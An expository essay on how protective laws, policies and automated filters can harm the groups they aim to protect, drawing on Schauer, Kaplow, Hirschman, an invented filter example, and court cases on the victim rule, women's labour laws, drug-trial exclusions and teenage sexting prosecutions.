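# Protective rules that harm the group they were written to protect

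## How a protective rule can hurt the people it protects

A protective rule is a law, policy or automated filter whose stated purpose is to shield a particular group from harm. These rules sometimes harm members of that group, and scholars have long disagreed about how often that happens and what it proves.

In 2017 a Maryland juvenile court found a 16-year-old girl delinquent, the juvenile counterpart of a criminal conviction, because she had sent two friends a one-minute video of herself in a consensual sexual act. The more serious of the two laws she had broken forbids distributing child pornography, and the legislature had passed it to protect children from sexual exploitation. Judge Getty (2019), writing for the majority of Maryland's highest court in *In re S.K.*, explained that the statute covers any "person" who distributes such images and that a minor is a person. Judge Hotten, dissenting,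 called it a statute "designed to protect her".

### Proxies and the cases they get wrong

Exploitation is hard to define and harder to prove, so Maryland's legislators tied the offence to things a court can check: an image, sexual conduct in it, a subject under 18, and an act of distribution. Each of these is a proxy, an easily checked feature that a rule uses in place of the harm it is meant to prevent. Rules also commonly use age as a proxy for immaturity and a particular word as a proxy for hostility. No proxy matches its harm perfectly. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones, and most rules are both.

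The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer built a general theory of rules on the mismatch between what a rule covers and what it is meant to prevent. He set it out in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), an article that condenses his book *Playing by the Rules*. Legislators who set the minimum driving age at 16 know that some 15-year-olds would drive responsibly and that some 40-year-olds do not. A restaurant sign reading "No dogs allowed" keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, but its wording does not exclude a bear.

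In Schauer's account, whether the sign is a rule depends on how the waiter treats it. A waiter who considers the reason for the sign and lets the guide dog in is using it as a rule of thumb, while one who turns the dog away because the sign forbids dogs is following a rule. Schauer calls such a generalization "entrenched" because it gives people a reason to act even where its purpose gives them none. Having rules therefore means accepting some wrong results. DeCew, reviewing the book, reports that Schauer does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective; a wrong result only raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

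A court or a moderator can apply a rule correctly and still catch a harmless case. Here, a rule "wrongly" catches someone when the result doesn't serve the rule's purpose. The Maryland majority may have read its statute correctly, but the statute would still have wrongly caught the girl in this sense, since nobody had exploited her.

### Why people choose crude proxies

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive safely is a standard, which leaves the driver and then the police officer to decide what safety required on that road on that day. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to make because somebody has to settle their content in advance, but standards usually cost more to use because people have to interpret them before acting and courts have to interpret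 them afterwards. People who can easily find out what the law requires are also more likely to comply with it.

By this reasoning, a rule looks best where the same situation keeps recurring, as almost every situation does on a large online platform. A program can check each new post against a list of forbidden words at almost no cost. Judging whether a post is cruel requires knowing something about who wrote it, to whom and in what tone, and somebody would have to work that out for every post.

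Kaplow also separates two questions that people often confuse: whether lawmakers settle a law's content before or after people act, and how detailed they make it. A rule settled in advance can be detailed. Maryland's legislators, for example, could have forbidden the distribution of sexual images of *another* person under 18, and courts could have applied that rule about as easily. The ease of applying rules explains why lawmakers use proxies, but it doesn't justify choosing the crudest one.

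Defenders of rules usually praise their predictability too. Schauer thinks this virtue is real but often overstated, and bases the case for rules on mistakes and power. Suppose officials who apply a rule faithfully make six bad decisions in a thousand, but would make ten if they could depart from it whenever they thought it foolish. Anyone who wants fewer bad decisions then has reason to prefer the rule, even though it will sometimes give a plainly wrong answer. A police officer who feels sure that an unauthorised wiretap would do good in one case may be wrong, and even if she is right, the power to make exceptions may properly belong to someone else. Crude proxies such as date of birth suit such rules because they are hard to dispute, even for someone trying to charm or bully a clerk.

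Schauer is willing to weigh mistakes by the harm they do as well as count them, but neither total shows who suffers, which is a gap in the argument when a rule is protective. Suppose that without the rule ten mistakes would have fallen on all sorts of people, and that under it six fall mostly on the children or the minority the rule was meant to protect. The six mistakes may then be worse than the ten.

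Schauer allows for exceptions. On his account, rules in American law have presumptive force, meaning that a judge follows a rule unless she cannot help noticing a strong reason not to. Narrowing a rule to admit the guide dog also seems to take less authority than widening it to ban the bear, which should make over-inclusion the easier fault to correct. But someone has to be in a position to notice the problem. A filter that removes posts automatically has no such person unless its operator provides one, for instance by hearing appeals.

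### Four routes to harm

Over-inclusion alone does not single anybody out. It becomes an injury to the protected group in particular in a few characteristic ways.

The person a rule protects may also meet its definition of an offender if the rule bans an act without requiring that one person do it to another. For example, under a law against making sexual images of children, a teenager who takes such a picture of herself is both the child in the picture and the person who made it.

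Members' own speech may look like an attack on their group. People who are insulted may repeat the insult when they report it to others or joke about it, and some groups adopt it as a friendly name (a reclaimed slur). A search for the insult finds all of these uses. Members also tend to mention their group more often than outsiders do when describing their lives, so a filter that flags the group's name will often flag what they say.

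A protective rule may block people who are trying to help. A ban on hateful words can remove a post that quotes them to condemn them, and a ban on discussing drugs can stop a nurse from explaining to drug users how to avoid an overdose. The rule can do this harm without being applied to any member of the protected group. Members lose the rebuttal or the warning, and they may never learn that anyone tried to send it.

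A protective rule may also lead the people it protects to move somewhere less safe. A 12-year-old shut out of a moderated service by an age limit can join an unmoderated one, or can stay by entering a false age, which may switch off the service's protections for children. Displacement can cause harm even when every decision under the rule is the one the rule was meant to produce. It also does not appear in the records of the service that applied the rule, so anyone who wants to measure it has to look elsewhere.

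### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics who say a protective rule "hurts the people it is meant to help" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

People who say a protective rule harms the group it protects may mean only that it wrongly catches some members of the group. One well-documented case is enough to show this, and the Maryland case is one. The claim is weak in one respect, because on Schauer's account practically every rule gets some cases wrong. But the error can be serious for the person concerned. The Maryland court put the girl on electronic monitoring and supervised probation.

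People who say a protective rule hurts the group it protects may mean that it wrongly catches members more often than other people. Showing this requires comparing the rates for members and for everyone else, since even a large number of cases is not enough. The rates must be calculated on the same basis, and the choice of basis matters more than one would expect.

The strongest claim is that a rule does the group more harm than it prevents. To support it, a critic has to estimate both harms and find a way to weigh them against each other. Prevented harm is hard to estimate because it never happened. A girl brought before a juvenile court has a case file, but there is no record of a child whom the same statute saved from exploitation by deterring a would-be distributor, and the child doesn't know it happened. This biases anecdotal evidence against protective rules. Displacement and the loss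 of help bias it the other way, since they are nearly as hard to see.

### An invented filter

An example with invented numbers shows how one of the three claims can be true while another is false. On a platform, 10,000 posts contain a word for a certain minority. Of these, 500 are attacks on the group and 9,500 are harmless, and members of the group wrote 7,000 of the harmless ones. The platform runs a filter that removes 80% of the attacks and mistakenly removes 20% of the harmless posts, which is its false positive rate.

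| Posts containing the word | Number | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the group | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Harmless, by members | 7,000 | 1,400 | 5,600 |
| Harmless, by other people | 2,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,300 | 7,700 |

The filter catches four in five attacks, but only 400 of the 2,300 posts it removes, or 17%, are attacks. Harmless posts outnumber attacks by nineteen to one, so even a modest error rate on harmless posts leads to more removals than a high success rate on attacks. Overall, the filter gets 80% of posts right, but a filter that removed nothing would get 95% right, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here.

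The filter removes 1,400 of members' harmless posts and spares them 400 attacks. The group gains if an attack does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a wrongful removal (1,400 ÷ 400 = 3.5), and loses if it does less.

The general condition is easy to write down. Let *A* be the number of attacks and *t* the share of them that the filter removes. Let *M* be the number of harmless posts by members and *f* the share of those that it wrongly removes. Let *a* be the harm that one attack does to the group, and *w* the harm that one wrongful removal does to it. The filter leaves the group worse off when

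*w* × *f* × *M* > *a* × *t* × *A*

or, rearranged, when

*a* / *w* < (*f* / *t*) × (*M* / *A*).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 14 = 3.5. Engineers can lower the first factor, *f* / *t*, by improving the filter. They can't change the second, *M* / *A*, because it depends on how people use the word. Suppose the same filter, with the same error rates, looked for an insult that members almost never use, so that members wrote only as many harmless posts containing it as there were attacks. The threshold would fall to 0.25, and the group would benefit as long as an attack did more than a quarter as much harm as a lost post. Whether a filter helps or hurts a group can therefore depend on which word it looks for.

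The filter burdens members of the minority more than other users, even though its false positive rate is the same for everybody. A harmless post has a 20% risk of being flagged whoever writes it, so a post-by-post audit would find no disparity. Suppose that 1,000 of the platform's 10,000 users belong to the minority. Members then lose an average of 1.4 harmless posts each, and other users about 0.06. The burden per person is about 25 times heavier for members, entirely because they use the word more. The per-post and per-person figures are both correct, and a study that reports only one of them can mislead.

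A group can bear most of a rule's mistakes and still benefit overall. If members think an attack is ten times as bad as a lost post, the 400 removed attacks are worth 4,000 lost posts to them, so they gain much more than they lose despite bearing most of the filter's mistakes. Conversely, a rule that wrongs members and outsiders equally often will leave the group worse off if it prevents almost no harm.

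The inequality covers only the filter's direct effect on members' posts. Some of the 500 harmless posts it removes from other people may have defended the group. If half of them did, and losing each one hurt the group as much as losing a member's own post, the threshold would rise from 3.5 to about 4.1. Attackers also adapt. If they learned to misspell the word and the catch rate fell to 40%, with errors on harmless posts unchanged, the threshold would double to 7. The table also leaves out members who give up and stop posting.

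Better data would not solve two remaining problems. First, the ratio *a* / *w* can't be measured from server data, and the group's members, who are the obvious people to ask, will disagree about it. Second, the sum treats the group as one person, but the members who suffer the worst attacks may not be those who lose the most posts. A filter can therefore benefit the group overall while making some members worse off to protect others.

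### The stock argument against reform

Another reason to keep net harm separate from the weaker claims is that "it hurts those it means to help" is among the oldest arguments against reform, and people have made it about good measures as well as bad ones. The economist Albert Hirschman called it the perversity thesis in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture drawn from the draft first chapter of *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). The thesis holds that an attempt to push society in one direction will move it in the opposite one. Hirschman argued that it appeals to critics of a measure whose goal is popular, because an open attack on the goal is unlikely to succeed. They endorse the goal instead and argue that the measure defeats it.

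Hirschman followed the perversity argument from the French Revolution through the extension of the vote to the welfare state. Critics of the English Poor Laws held that relief encouraged idleness and so bred poverty, and in 1833 Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the laws the "arch-creator of distress". Parliament rewrote them in 1834 and confined relief to workhouses, whose conditions were harsh enough to deter applicants, so a reform based on the perversity argument can evidently hurt the poor too. The new system provoked riots and angered Dickens, and by Hirschman's account it discredited the perversity argument against poor relief for a long time. In the United States, Charles Murray's *Losing Ground* (1984) later made nearly the same charge against welfare payments.

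Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur, but doubted that they are nearly as common as people allege. Usually, he argued, a side effect reduces the benefit but "some positive margin survives". Compulsory seat belts may make some drivers careless and so cause a few crashes, but they are unlikely to raise the number of fatal accidents. Even the minimum wage, a favourite example of perverse effects among economists, need not reduce workers' incomes, since higher pay may raise productivity. Hirschman added that because policy-making is repetitive, officials have a good chance of noticing and correcting a perverse tendency.

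That last reason is weaker for some protective rules than for others, because it depends on whoever can change the rule learning of the damage. An employer or a school that applies a rule to people it sees every day may well find out. Discovery is less likely when a program deletes posts and their authors never complain, or when the people driven off by a rule have already left.

Later writers have found the same pattern in other debates. Driver's *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia* shows that mainstream critics of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 seldom attacked it directly. They instead used three arguments Hirschman had identified: that a reform will worsen the problem it targets (perversity), change nothing (futility) or endanger an earlier achievement (jeopardy). Sunstein's *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) finds all three in recent objections to "nudges", policies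 that steer people's choices without forbidding anything. It concludes that evidence sometimes supports these arguments but that they are often speculation. A reply, *The rhetoric of reaction extended* (2023), objects that labelling sceptics of nudges this way is itself "a rather striking rhetorical move".

The retort has some force. Progressives out of power use the perversity thesis too, as Hirschman acknowledged, and many complaints about over-broad child protection laws or hate-speech filters come from people who share the goals of those measures. Recognising an argument as familiar also does not refute it, which Hirschman conceded in a later book, in a passage quoted by a hostile notice in the Mises Review. The charge's familiarity is therefore a reason to ask for evidence in each case, not to assume the answer. The evidence on seat belts is at least manageable, because the deaths that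 belts prevent can be compared directly with the deaths that careless driving causes. Wrongful prosecutions and prevented exploitation have no such common unit, and often nobody has counted either.

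## Protected victims and protected workers before the internet

English judges dealt with a wrongful prosecution of this kind in *R v Tyrrell* (1894). Parliament had made it a crime for a man to have sex with a girl between 13 and 16, and a jury convicted a girl of that age of aiding and abetting a man who committed the crime with her. Under the ordinary law of accomplices, anyone who helps or encourages a crime shares the guilt for it, so the jury had a basis for convicting her. The appeal judges quashed the conviction without weighing one harm against another. Parliament had passed the Act to protect girls and had written nothing in it about punishing a girl for her own part, so the judges did not believe it had meant to make her a criminal.

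Under the victim rule, a court may not punish people for an offence that the legislature created to protect people like them. The legal scholar Glanville Williams (1990), in *Victims and other exempt parties in crime*, derived the rule from the principle that courts should not use the general law of complicity and conspiracy to defeat what Parliament intended when it created a particular offence.

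### A railway journey under the Mann Act

American judges later reached a similar result on narrower grounds. The Mann Act of 1910, also known as the White Slave Traffic Act, made it a federal crime to transport a woman or girl between states for prostitution or "any other immoral purpose". Prosecutors soon charged women with conspiring in their own transportation, and the U.S. Supreme Court allowed such charges in *United States v. Holte* (1915). Justice Holmes urged courts to abandon "the illusion that the woman always is the victim", giving the example of a prostitute who plans the trip to blackmail the man and buys the tickets herself.

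*Gebardi v. United States* (1932) concerned an unmarried couple who had taken several such journeys. The man had bought both tickets for at least one trip, and the woman had agreed beforehand to go. The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether she had broken the Mann Act itself, which applied to anyone who "aids or assists" the transportation. Justice Stone wrote that Congress had drafted the Act to cover women who consented but had set no penalty for them. Her agreement alone did not make her an accomplice, just as courts had not treated the buyer of illegal liquor as an accomplice in the sale.

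The conspiracy charge was harder to answer, because people can be guilty of conspiring to commit a crime that they could not commit themselves. Someone who is not bankrupt can conspire with a bankrupt to hide the bankrupt's property. But Congress had expected the woman to agree in every case where nobody forced or frightened her. If her agreement amounted to a conspiracy, prosecutors could use an older conspiracy statute to take away the immunity that the Mann Act gave her. The Court reversed her conviction, and the man's as well because he had conspired with nobody else.

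### Who the victim rule leaves out

Stone based the woman's immunity on Congress's choice to leave her acquiescence unpunished, and he never called her a victim. He compared her to a girl under the age of consent, citing *Tyrrell*, but also to someone who needs no protection, the unmarried partner in an adultery where the law punished only the married one. He did not extend the immunity to a woman who proposed the trip or bought the tickets, so in American law a protected person who takes the initiative may lose the exemption.

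In English law, a victim does not commit a crime by encouraging or assisting an offence that exists to protect her. Section 51 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* sets out this exemption, which applies only to someone who belongs to the protected group and would be the victim of the offence. The official notes to the Act give the example of a girl of 12 who urges a man of 40 to have sex with her and wants him to do it. She commits no offence, because Parliament created the crime of child rape to protect children under 13 and she would have been its victim. If she urged him to have sex with a classmate instead, section 51 would not exempt her, because she would not be the victim.

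Judges have also disagreed about who belongs to the protected group. Victorian abortion law punished a woman for trying to end her own pregnancy only if she was pregnant, while it punished anyone else who tried to end it even if she was not. Parliament arguably meant to exempt women who wrongly believed they were pregnant. But English courts held in 1890 that such a woman could conspire to procure her own abortion, and in 1908 that she could be an accessory to it. Williams doubted the 1908 decision because the court might well have found that Parliament intended to exempt her.

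The rule's largest gap is its failure to clearly protect a person who carries out the forbidden act herself. *Tyrrell* and *Gebardi* freed women from liability for a man's crime, but neither woman had done what the statute forbade. Williams pointed out that when two people under 16 had sex, a court could "logically" convict the girl of indecent assault on the boy, since the law protected him too. He assumed that nobody would charge her. Prosecutors have since charged teenagers who photographed themselves, and defence lawyers who cite *Gebardi* in those appeals have to argue that the rule also covers people who committed the act themselves.

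### Shorter hours for women

Legislators also protect people by keeping them away from danger. Those people then lose wages or opportunities, which immunity from prosecution does not restore.

In *Muller v. Oregon* (1908) the US Supreme Court upheld a law that limited women in factories and laundries to ten hours of work a day. Three years earlier it had struck down a similar limit for New York bakers because it interfered with their freedom to make contracts. Louis Brandeis, the lawyer who defended Oregon's law, therefore had to show that women were different. His brief contained two pages of legal argument and about 95 on the effects of long hours on health, safety, morals and childbirth. He argued that women's health concerned the public because women were the mothers of future generations, so the law was also meant to protect children not yet born.

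Most states passed laws of this type, including bans on night work, limits on lifting and minimum wages for women only. *Protection for Whom?* (Doepke, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) argues that they spread because men wanted less competition for jobs. In its model, the laws benefit unskilled men in industry who are single or whose wives stay at home. A man whose wife has a job loses, because the law costs her more than it adds to his pay. US census data show that these two groups who gain were in the majority from about 1910 to 1960, roughly when the laws flourished. Legislators also left out domestic servants and farm workers, which makes little sense if the aim was to protect every woman's health. In a Northwestern University announcement (2025), Matthias Doepke called the laws "a form of labor-market discrimination that is best left behind".

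A law passed by a self-interested majority can still help women, so its effect on their jobs has to be measured separately. Elisabeth Landes argued in 1980 that limits on hours had reduced both the number of women at work and the time they worked. In *Maximum Hours Legislation and Female Employment*, Goldin (1988) found that the laws had shortened the working day only slightly by 1920, that hours had fallen about as much for men, whom the laws did not cover, and that women's share of manufacturing jobs had not fallen. Her result also weakens the case for the laws, since a limit that barely shortened the day can't have spared many women from exhaustion.

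Newer studies find different effects for different kinds of law. In *The Economics of Gender-Specific Minimum Wage Legislation*, Marchingiglio and Poyker found no effect of women's minimum wages in one comparison, but about 3% lower female employment when they compared neighbouring counties across state borders. In *Female-Specific Labor Regulation and Employment*, Haddad and Kattan (2024) found that night-work and health and safety laws raised women's likelihood of employment by about 4% to 8%. They suggest that the laws made jobs more pleasant or made paid work seem more respectable.

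Only some protective laws, therefore, cost women jobs. But employment figures alone do not show whether the laws were good for women. A woman who lost a better-paid night shift and found day work would still count as employed, and the gains that Haddad and Kattan found went mainly to younger women and to married women without children.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 ended most of these laws by forbidding employers to discriminate by sex. In 1969 a federal appeals court ruled for Lorena Weeks. A telephone company had refused her a job because it involved lifting more than 30 pounds. The judges said each woman could decide for herself whether to take such work.

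### Lead in the battery plant

Employers could still adopt protective rules of their own. In 1982 Johnson Controls, a battery maker, barred women from jobs with high exposure to lead unless they had medical proof that they could not have children. Lead can harm a fetus, and eight employees had become pregnant with high levels of it in their blood. One woman had herself sterilised to keep her job. Another, who was 50 and divorced, lost pay when the company transferred her. Yet the company refused leave to a man who wanted to lower his lead level before becoming a father.

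All nine justices ruled against the company in *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991). Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, held that an employer may reserve a job for one sex only if sex affects the ability to do it, and fertile women made batteries as well as anyone. He also wrote that decisions about the welfare of future children belonged to their parents. The company had feared lawsuits from injured children, but the majority thought such liability remote if an employer warned its workers and was not negligent. Three justices were less sure and would have let an employer try to justify an exclusion by the cost of the lawsuits it would prevent.

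### Drug trials without women

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had applied the same criterion in a 1977 guideline, which recommended that companies exclude any premenopausal woman capable of becoming pregnant from the earliest trials of a new drug until they had tested its effects on reproduction and had some evidence that it worked. According to a later FDA account, *Gender Studies in Product Development*, the agency did so because thalidomide and DES had injured the children of women who took them while pregnant, and because early trials offered volunteers no clear medical benefit to set against such a risk. The guideline exempted women with life-threatening diseases.

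Researchers applied the exclusion to women of reproductive age even if they used contraception or were not sexually active, and many took it to cover all women (Kovalsky and Levitan, 2026, *Science policies and practice of including and excluding women from clinical studies*). This mattered because companies use the earliest trials to set doses.

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 1994 that the exclusion had also led companies to leave women out of the large later trials, according to *Women's Health* (2001), a report by the GAO, the investigative office of Congress. David Kessler, then the commissioner of the FDA, disagreed, saying that women's share of participants had generally matched their share of patients, though companies had not routinely analysed the results by sex. The agency conceded in its 1993 guideline, quoted in *Twenty years and still counting*, that the old policy might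 have led to "a paucity of information about the effects of drugs in women".

The exemption for life-threatening diseases did not guarantee women a place in trials either. In 1992, 1,151 of the 14,799 participants (8%) in the main US network of AIDS trials were women, according to *Advancing the inclusion of pregnant and lactating populations in HIV PrEP research*. Most American AIDS patients were men at the time, so the guideline cannot explain the whole imbalance.

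Critics often cite drugs that regulators or manufacturers later withdrew. The GAO's *Drug Safety* (2001) counted ten since 1997, eight of which posed greater risks to women. Four of the eight may have done so because doctors prescribed them more often to women. Both sexes widely used the other four. Three of those, the antihistamines Seldane and Hismanal and the stomach drug Propulsid, could cause a fatal disturbance of heart rhythm to which women are more prone. The FDA approved all three between 1985 and July 1993, while the guideline was in force or within days of its end.

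The timing fits the critics' case but doesn't prove it. A disturbance too rare to notice among several thousand patients would not have shown up in a small early trial, although including more women might have revealed that their hearts reacted more strongly than men's. Jenkins, Munoz and colleagues (2021), in *Food and Drug Administration Beyond the 2001 Government Accountability Office Report*, a review written partly by FDA officials, counted 19 safety withdrawals from 2001 to the start of 2018. That is about one a year, down from more than two, but the agency had also tightened its checks for liver damage, so the inclusion of women can't explain the whole decline.

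A broader claim, that women suffer harmful drug reactions up to twice as often as men, depends on whether researchers account for how many women and men take each drug. Rushovich, Gompers and colleagues (2023), in *Adverse Drug Events by Sex After Adjusting for Baseline Rates of Drug Use*, combined almost 20 million reports to the FDA with survey data on who took which drugs. For a typical drug, women had 45% more reports than men. Adjusting for the number of users reduced the gap to 15%, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

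The 1977 guideline was also only one cause of women's absence from medical research. A large American trial of advice on smoking and cholesterol, begun in 1973, enrolled 12,866 men and no women. It mostly tested counselling, so fear of birth defects can hardly explain its design. There is evidence that the guideline left doctors knowing less about doses for women, but not enough for a firm estimate of how many women it injured.

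The gap is clearest for pregnant women, whom researchers continued to exclude. Gerbier and Panchaud (2023), in *Specialty grand challenge editorial innovative approaches for pharmacoepidemiologic research in pregnancy*, report that at least half of women take some drug while pregnant. They also cite an estimate that nearly 98% of the drugs the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010 had an undetermined risk of birth defects. Pregnant women kept out of trials still face that risk as patients, with less monitoring for harm.

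### Exemption or individual judgment

The judges in *Tyrrell* and *Gebardi* kept the protective law but exempted the person it protected. The exemption barely weakens the law, since the man who committed the forbidden act is as guilty as before. It also suits people whose consent has no legal effect, because nobody has to decide how well a 12-year-old understood what she was asking for.

Women whom a rule shut out of a factory or a trial needed to be allowed to choose. In 1993 the FDA dropped its restriction on women in trials and gave review boards, investigators and patients a greater say in who should take part. The FDA's *Evaluation of Sex Differences in Clinical Investigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that replaced it: pregnancy tests, advice on contraception, and a warning to volunteers when animal studies of reproduction are incomplete. These take more work than checking a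 volunteer's sex and age, as Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards would predict. They also depend on the person deciding being free to refuse and understanding the risk. Some ethicists think it is unfair to leave so much of the work of assessing risk to volunteers, and a worker who needs her wages may be less free to refuse than a volunteer.

Individual judgment can also lead to the same exclusions as the old rule if the people deciding still have the same reasons to exclude women. Drug companies still worried that a child harmed before birth could sue on reaching adulthood. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Plans to Get Tough On Clinical Trials That Don't Include Women* reported that about a quarter of some 4,000 trials examined from the years after the reversal still excluded women solely because they could become pregnant. In the drug applications that the GAO reviewed in 2001,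 women made up 52% of all participants but only 22% of those in the earliest safety trials. In 2000 the FDA gained the power to halt research on life-threatening conditions that excluded people for their reproductive potential, but it had never used that power when the GAO reported a year later.

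## Teenagers prosecuted under child pornography laws: the court cases

American legislators wrote their child pornography laws to break up a trade that adults ran. A Senate report of 1977 described child pornography and child prostitution as "highly organized, multimillion dollar industries" and cited a researcher who had found more than 260 magazines showing children, some aged three to five, in sexual acts. Justice White repeated those findings in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that allowed states to ban the trade outright. According to Getty, only six states had laws against using children to make pornography when Congress first acted in 1977, and 47 had them five years later.

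### Why the statutes reach so far

Existing obscenity law did not cover every film made by abusing a child. Judges treated a work as obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appealed to a prurient interest in sex, showed sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacked serious value. In 1977 New York therefore made it a crime to promote any performance that included sexual conduct by a child under 16, whether or not it was obscene. "Promote" covered giving, lending and mailing as well as selling.

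Paul Ferber, who owned a Manhattan shop for sexual material, sold an undercover officer two films of young boys masturbating. A jury acquitted him of promoting an obscene performance but convicted him under the broader section, and he was sentenced to 45 days in prison. New York's highest court reversed the conviction because the section also covered material that the First Amendment normally protects. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, though not all the justices joined White's opinion.

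Later courts have returned to two of White's reasons, both from a passage that Getty quotes at length. White wrote that the pictures are "a permanent record of the children's participation", so circulating them adds to the harm. He also thought that police could not stop the abuse by pursuing only the producers, who work in secret. Sellers have to be visible to find buyers, and he thought severe penalties for them might "dry up the market".

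Both reasons favour an offence with few elements to prove. Circulating a picture harms the child whether or not the sender wants money for it, and police trying to close a market need a charge that fits everyone in the distribution chain. The Court had agreed to decide a question about children "made to engage in sexual conduct for commercial purposes", but New York's section did not require proof of compulsion or commerce, and neither did the laws of many other states.

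Maryland's legislators widened the state's child pornography law over about a decade. In 1978 they banned involving a child under 16 in making obscene matter. They banned distribution in 1985, and in 1989 they raised the protected age to 18. A delegate testified that the 1989 change would "send a message to people who would exploit minors". The age of consent was 16, so 16- and 17-year-olds could lawfully have sex, but it was illegal for anyone, including them, to film it.

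A girl under 18 who texts a friend a video of herself having sex meets every element of Maryland's offence of distributing child pornography. The state's code defines a minor as an individual under 18, and its definition of a "person" includes any individual, so a minor can commit the offence. Texting the video counts as distributing it, the video depicts a minor engaged in sexual conduct, and no element requires the sender and the minor to be different people. Legislators had little reason to address this when distributing a film meant copying it and sending it by post or selling it in a shop. By the time courts had to decide the point, about one teenager in seven had sent a sexual message or picture by phone (sexting), according to a 2018 review cited in the Colorado Supreme Court's *People In the Interest of T.B.* (2019).

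### A couple's photographs in Florida

The Florida Senate's published text of the offence matches New York's almost word for word, except that it covers children up to 18. In 2004 a 16-year-old girl, A.H., and her 17-year-old boyfriend took 117 digital photographs of themselves naked and engaged in sexual behaviour, then emailed them from her home to another computer. Prosecutors accepted that the couple had shown the pictures to nobody else, but charged both with producing, directing or promoting a sexual performance by a child, and also charged the boy with possession.

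A.H. argued that the prosecution violated her right to privacy under Florida's constitution. In 1995 the state's supreme court had held that this right barred a prosecution of one minor for having sex with another. She also pointed out that she was younger than her supposed victim. After the trial judge rejected the argument, she pleaded no contest, kept her right to appeal, and received probation.

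In *AH v. State* (2007), Florida's First District Court of Appeal ruled 2–1 against a teenager prosecuted over photographs of herself having sex with another teenager. Judge Wolf wrote that even if the constitution protected the sex, it did not protect the photographs, because neither teenager could reasonably expect the other to keep them private. Teenage relationships end, he reasoned, and one partner might sell the pictures or show them to friends to boast. Hackers might also break into either computer. He concluded that Florida had a strong interest in preventing such pictures from existing at all, and that the statute protected minors "from their own lack of judgment".

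The risks Wolf described are real, but in each of them someone other than the girl does the harm, such as a boyfriend who shows the pictures to others or a thief who steals them. Judge Padovano, dissenting, observed that a printed photograph can also fall out of a lost purse or reach the wrong address, and that nobody would say its owner had given up her privacy. He thought the state had used a law against abuse by others "to punish a child for her own mistake".

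Padovano also distinguished the 1996 precedent on which the majority relied. In that case a boy had filmed himself having sex with a younger girl and played the tape to someone else while she was absent. Applying the statute to him served its intended purpose, even though he was a minor, because he had exposed another child, which A.H. had not done.

### A course or a felony charge in Pennsylvania

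In October 2008 school officials in Tunkhannock, Pennsylvania, found photographs of nude and partly dressed girls on several students' phones and learned that boys had been trading them. George Skumanick, the county's district attorney, wrote to the parents of between 16 and 20 students, some of whom had the pictures on their phones and others who only appeared in them. He offered a six-to-nine-month course that he had developed with a victims' centre. He said that participation was voluntary, but that he would file charges against anyone who did not take part.

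*Miller v. Mitchell* (2010), a decision of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, describes the offer District Attorney George Skumanick made to students. They would accept probation, pay $100 and write a report on what they had done, why it was wrong and whether they had created a victim. The syllabus for the girls' course promised an understanding of "what it means to be a girl in today's society". By his count, Skumanick made the offer to 13 girls and three boys, although boys had traded the pictures.

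Three girls and their mothers refused and sued. One photograph, then two years old, showed two of the girls at 12 or 13 in opaque white bras, one talking on the phone and the other making a peace sign. The third girl, whom the court called Nancy Doe, appeared topless in a towel, as if she had just left the shower. Skumanick had told one of the mothers that the photograph of the girls in bras was child pornography because they had posed "provocatively". When a father asked who decided what "provocatively" meant, Skumanick declined to answer.

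In March 2009, a federal judge stopped Skumanick from filing charges. Skumanick lost an election that November, and Jeff Mitchell replaced him in the case, which had begun as *Miller v. Skumanick*. By the time of the appeal, the prosecutors had promised not to charge the two girls photographed in bras, so only Nancy Doe's claim remained.

The appeals judges asked whether a prosecution would punish Nancy Doe and her mother for refusing the course, and thought it probably would. They did not ask whether a girl can be guilty of distributing her own picture. The report would have compelled Nancy to say she had done wrong, which the judges took to mean morally rather than legally wrong, according to *Third Circuit Upholds Injunction of Threatened "Sexting" Prosecution* (2010), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The course also interfered with her mother's right to bring her up. The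 judges said a district attorney may not impose "his ideas of morality and gender roles" on other people's children, Education Week (2010) reported.

The families' claim depended on the lack of evidence that Nancy Doe had helped distribute the photograph. Without such evidence, the judges found no probable cause to charge her, according to the ABA Journal's *3rd Circuit Bars Child Porn Prosecution of Teen in Sexting Photo*. The Juvenile Law Center's *Miller v. Skumanick*, a summary by an organisation that supported the girls in court, adds that the judges left open whether the photograph was child pornography. The trial judge made the ban on charges permanent in April 2010. The ruling offers much less protection to a girl who sent the picture herself than to one who merely appears in it, because a prosecutor could point to the sending as evidence of distribution.

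### An unwanted picture in Washington

Eric Gray was 17 when he texted a photograph of his erect penis to a 22-year-old woman who had once worked for his mother. He had been making harassing calls to her for a year, and his message also mentioned her daughter. Gray had Asperger's syndrome and already had to register as a sex offender because of an earlier case. Prosecutors charged him with telephone harassment. Because he was a minor and the photograph was of himself, they also charged him with dealing in depictions of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. After the court found him guilty of the depictions charge, they agreed to drop the harassment charge. He received 30 days' confinement and 150 hours of community service, and the court again ordered him to register.

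In *State of Washington v. Eric D. Gray* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court upheld Gray's conviction by six votes to three. Justice Owens, writing for the majority, relied on the statute's definitions, much as the Maryland judges later would. She added that the legislature had expressly exempted minors from a different offence in the same chapter, so it knew how to write an exception. The legislature's stated aim was to stamp out child pornography "at all levels in the distribution chain", which she read to include a minor taking the picture. Gray's lawyers warned that this reading would also make criminals of teenagers who willingly exchange pictures. Owens replied that the case did not involve those facts and declined to decide the point.

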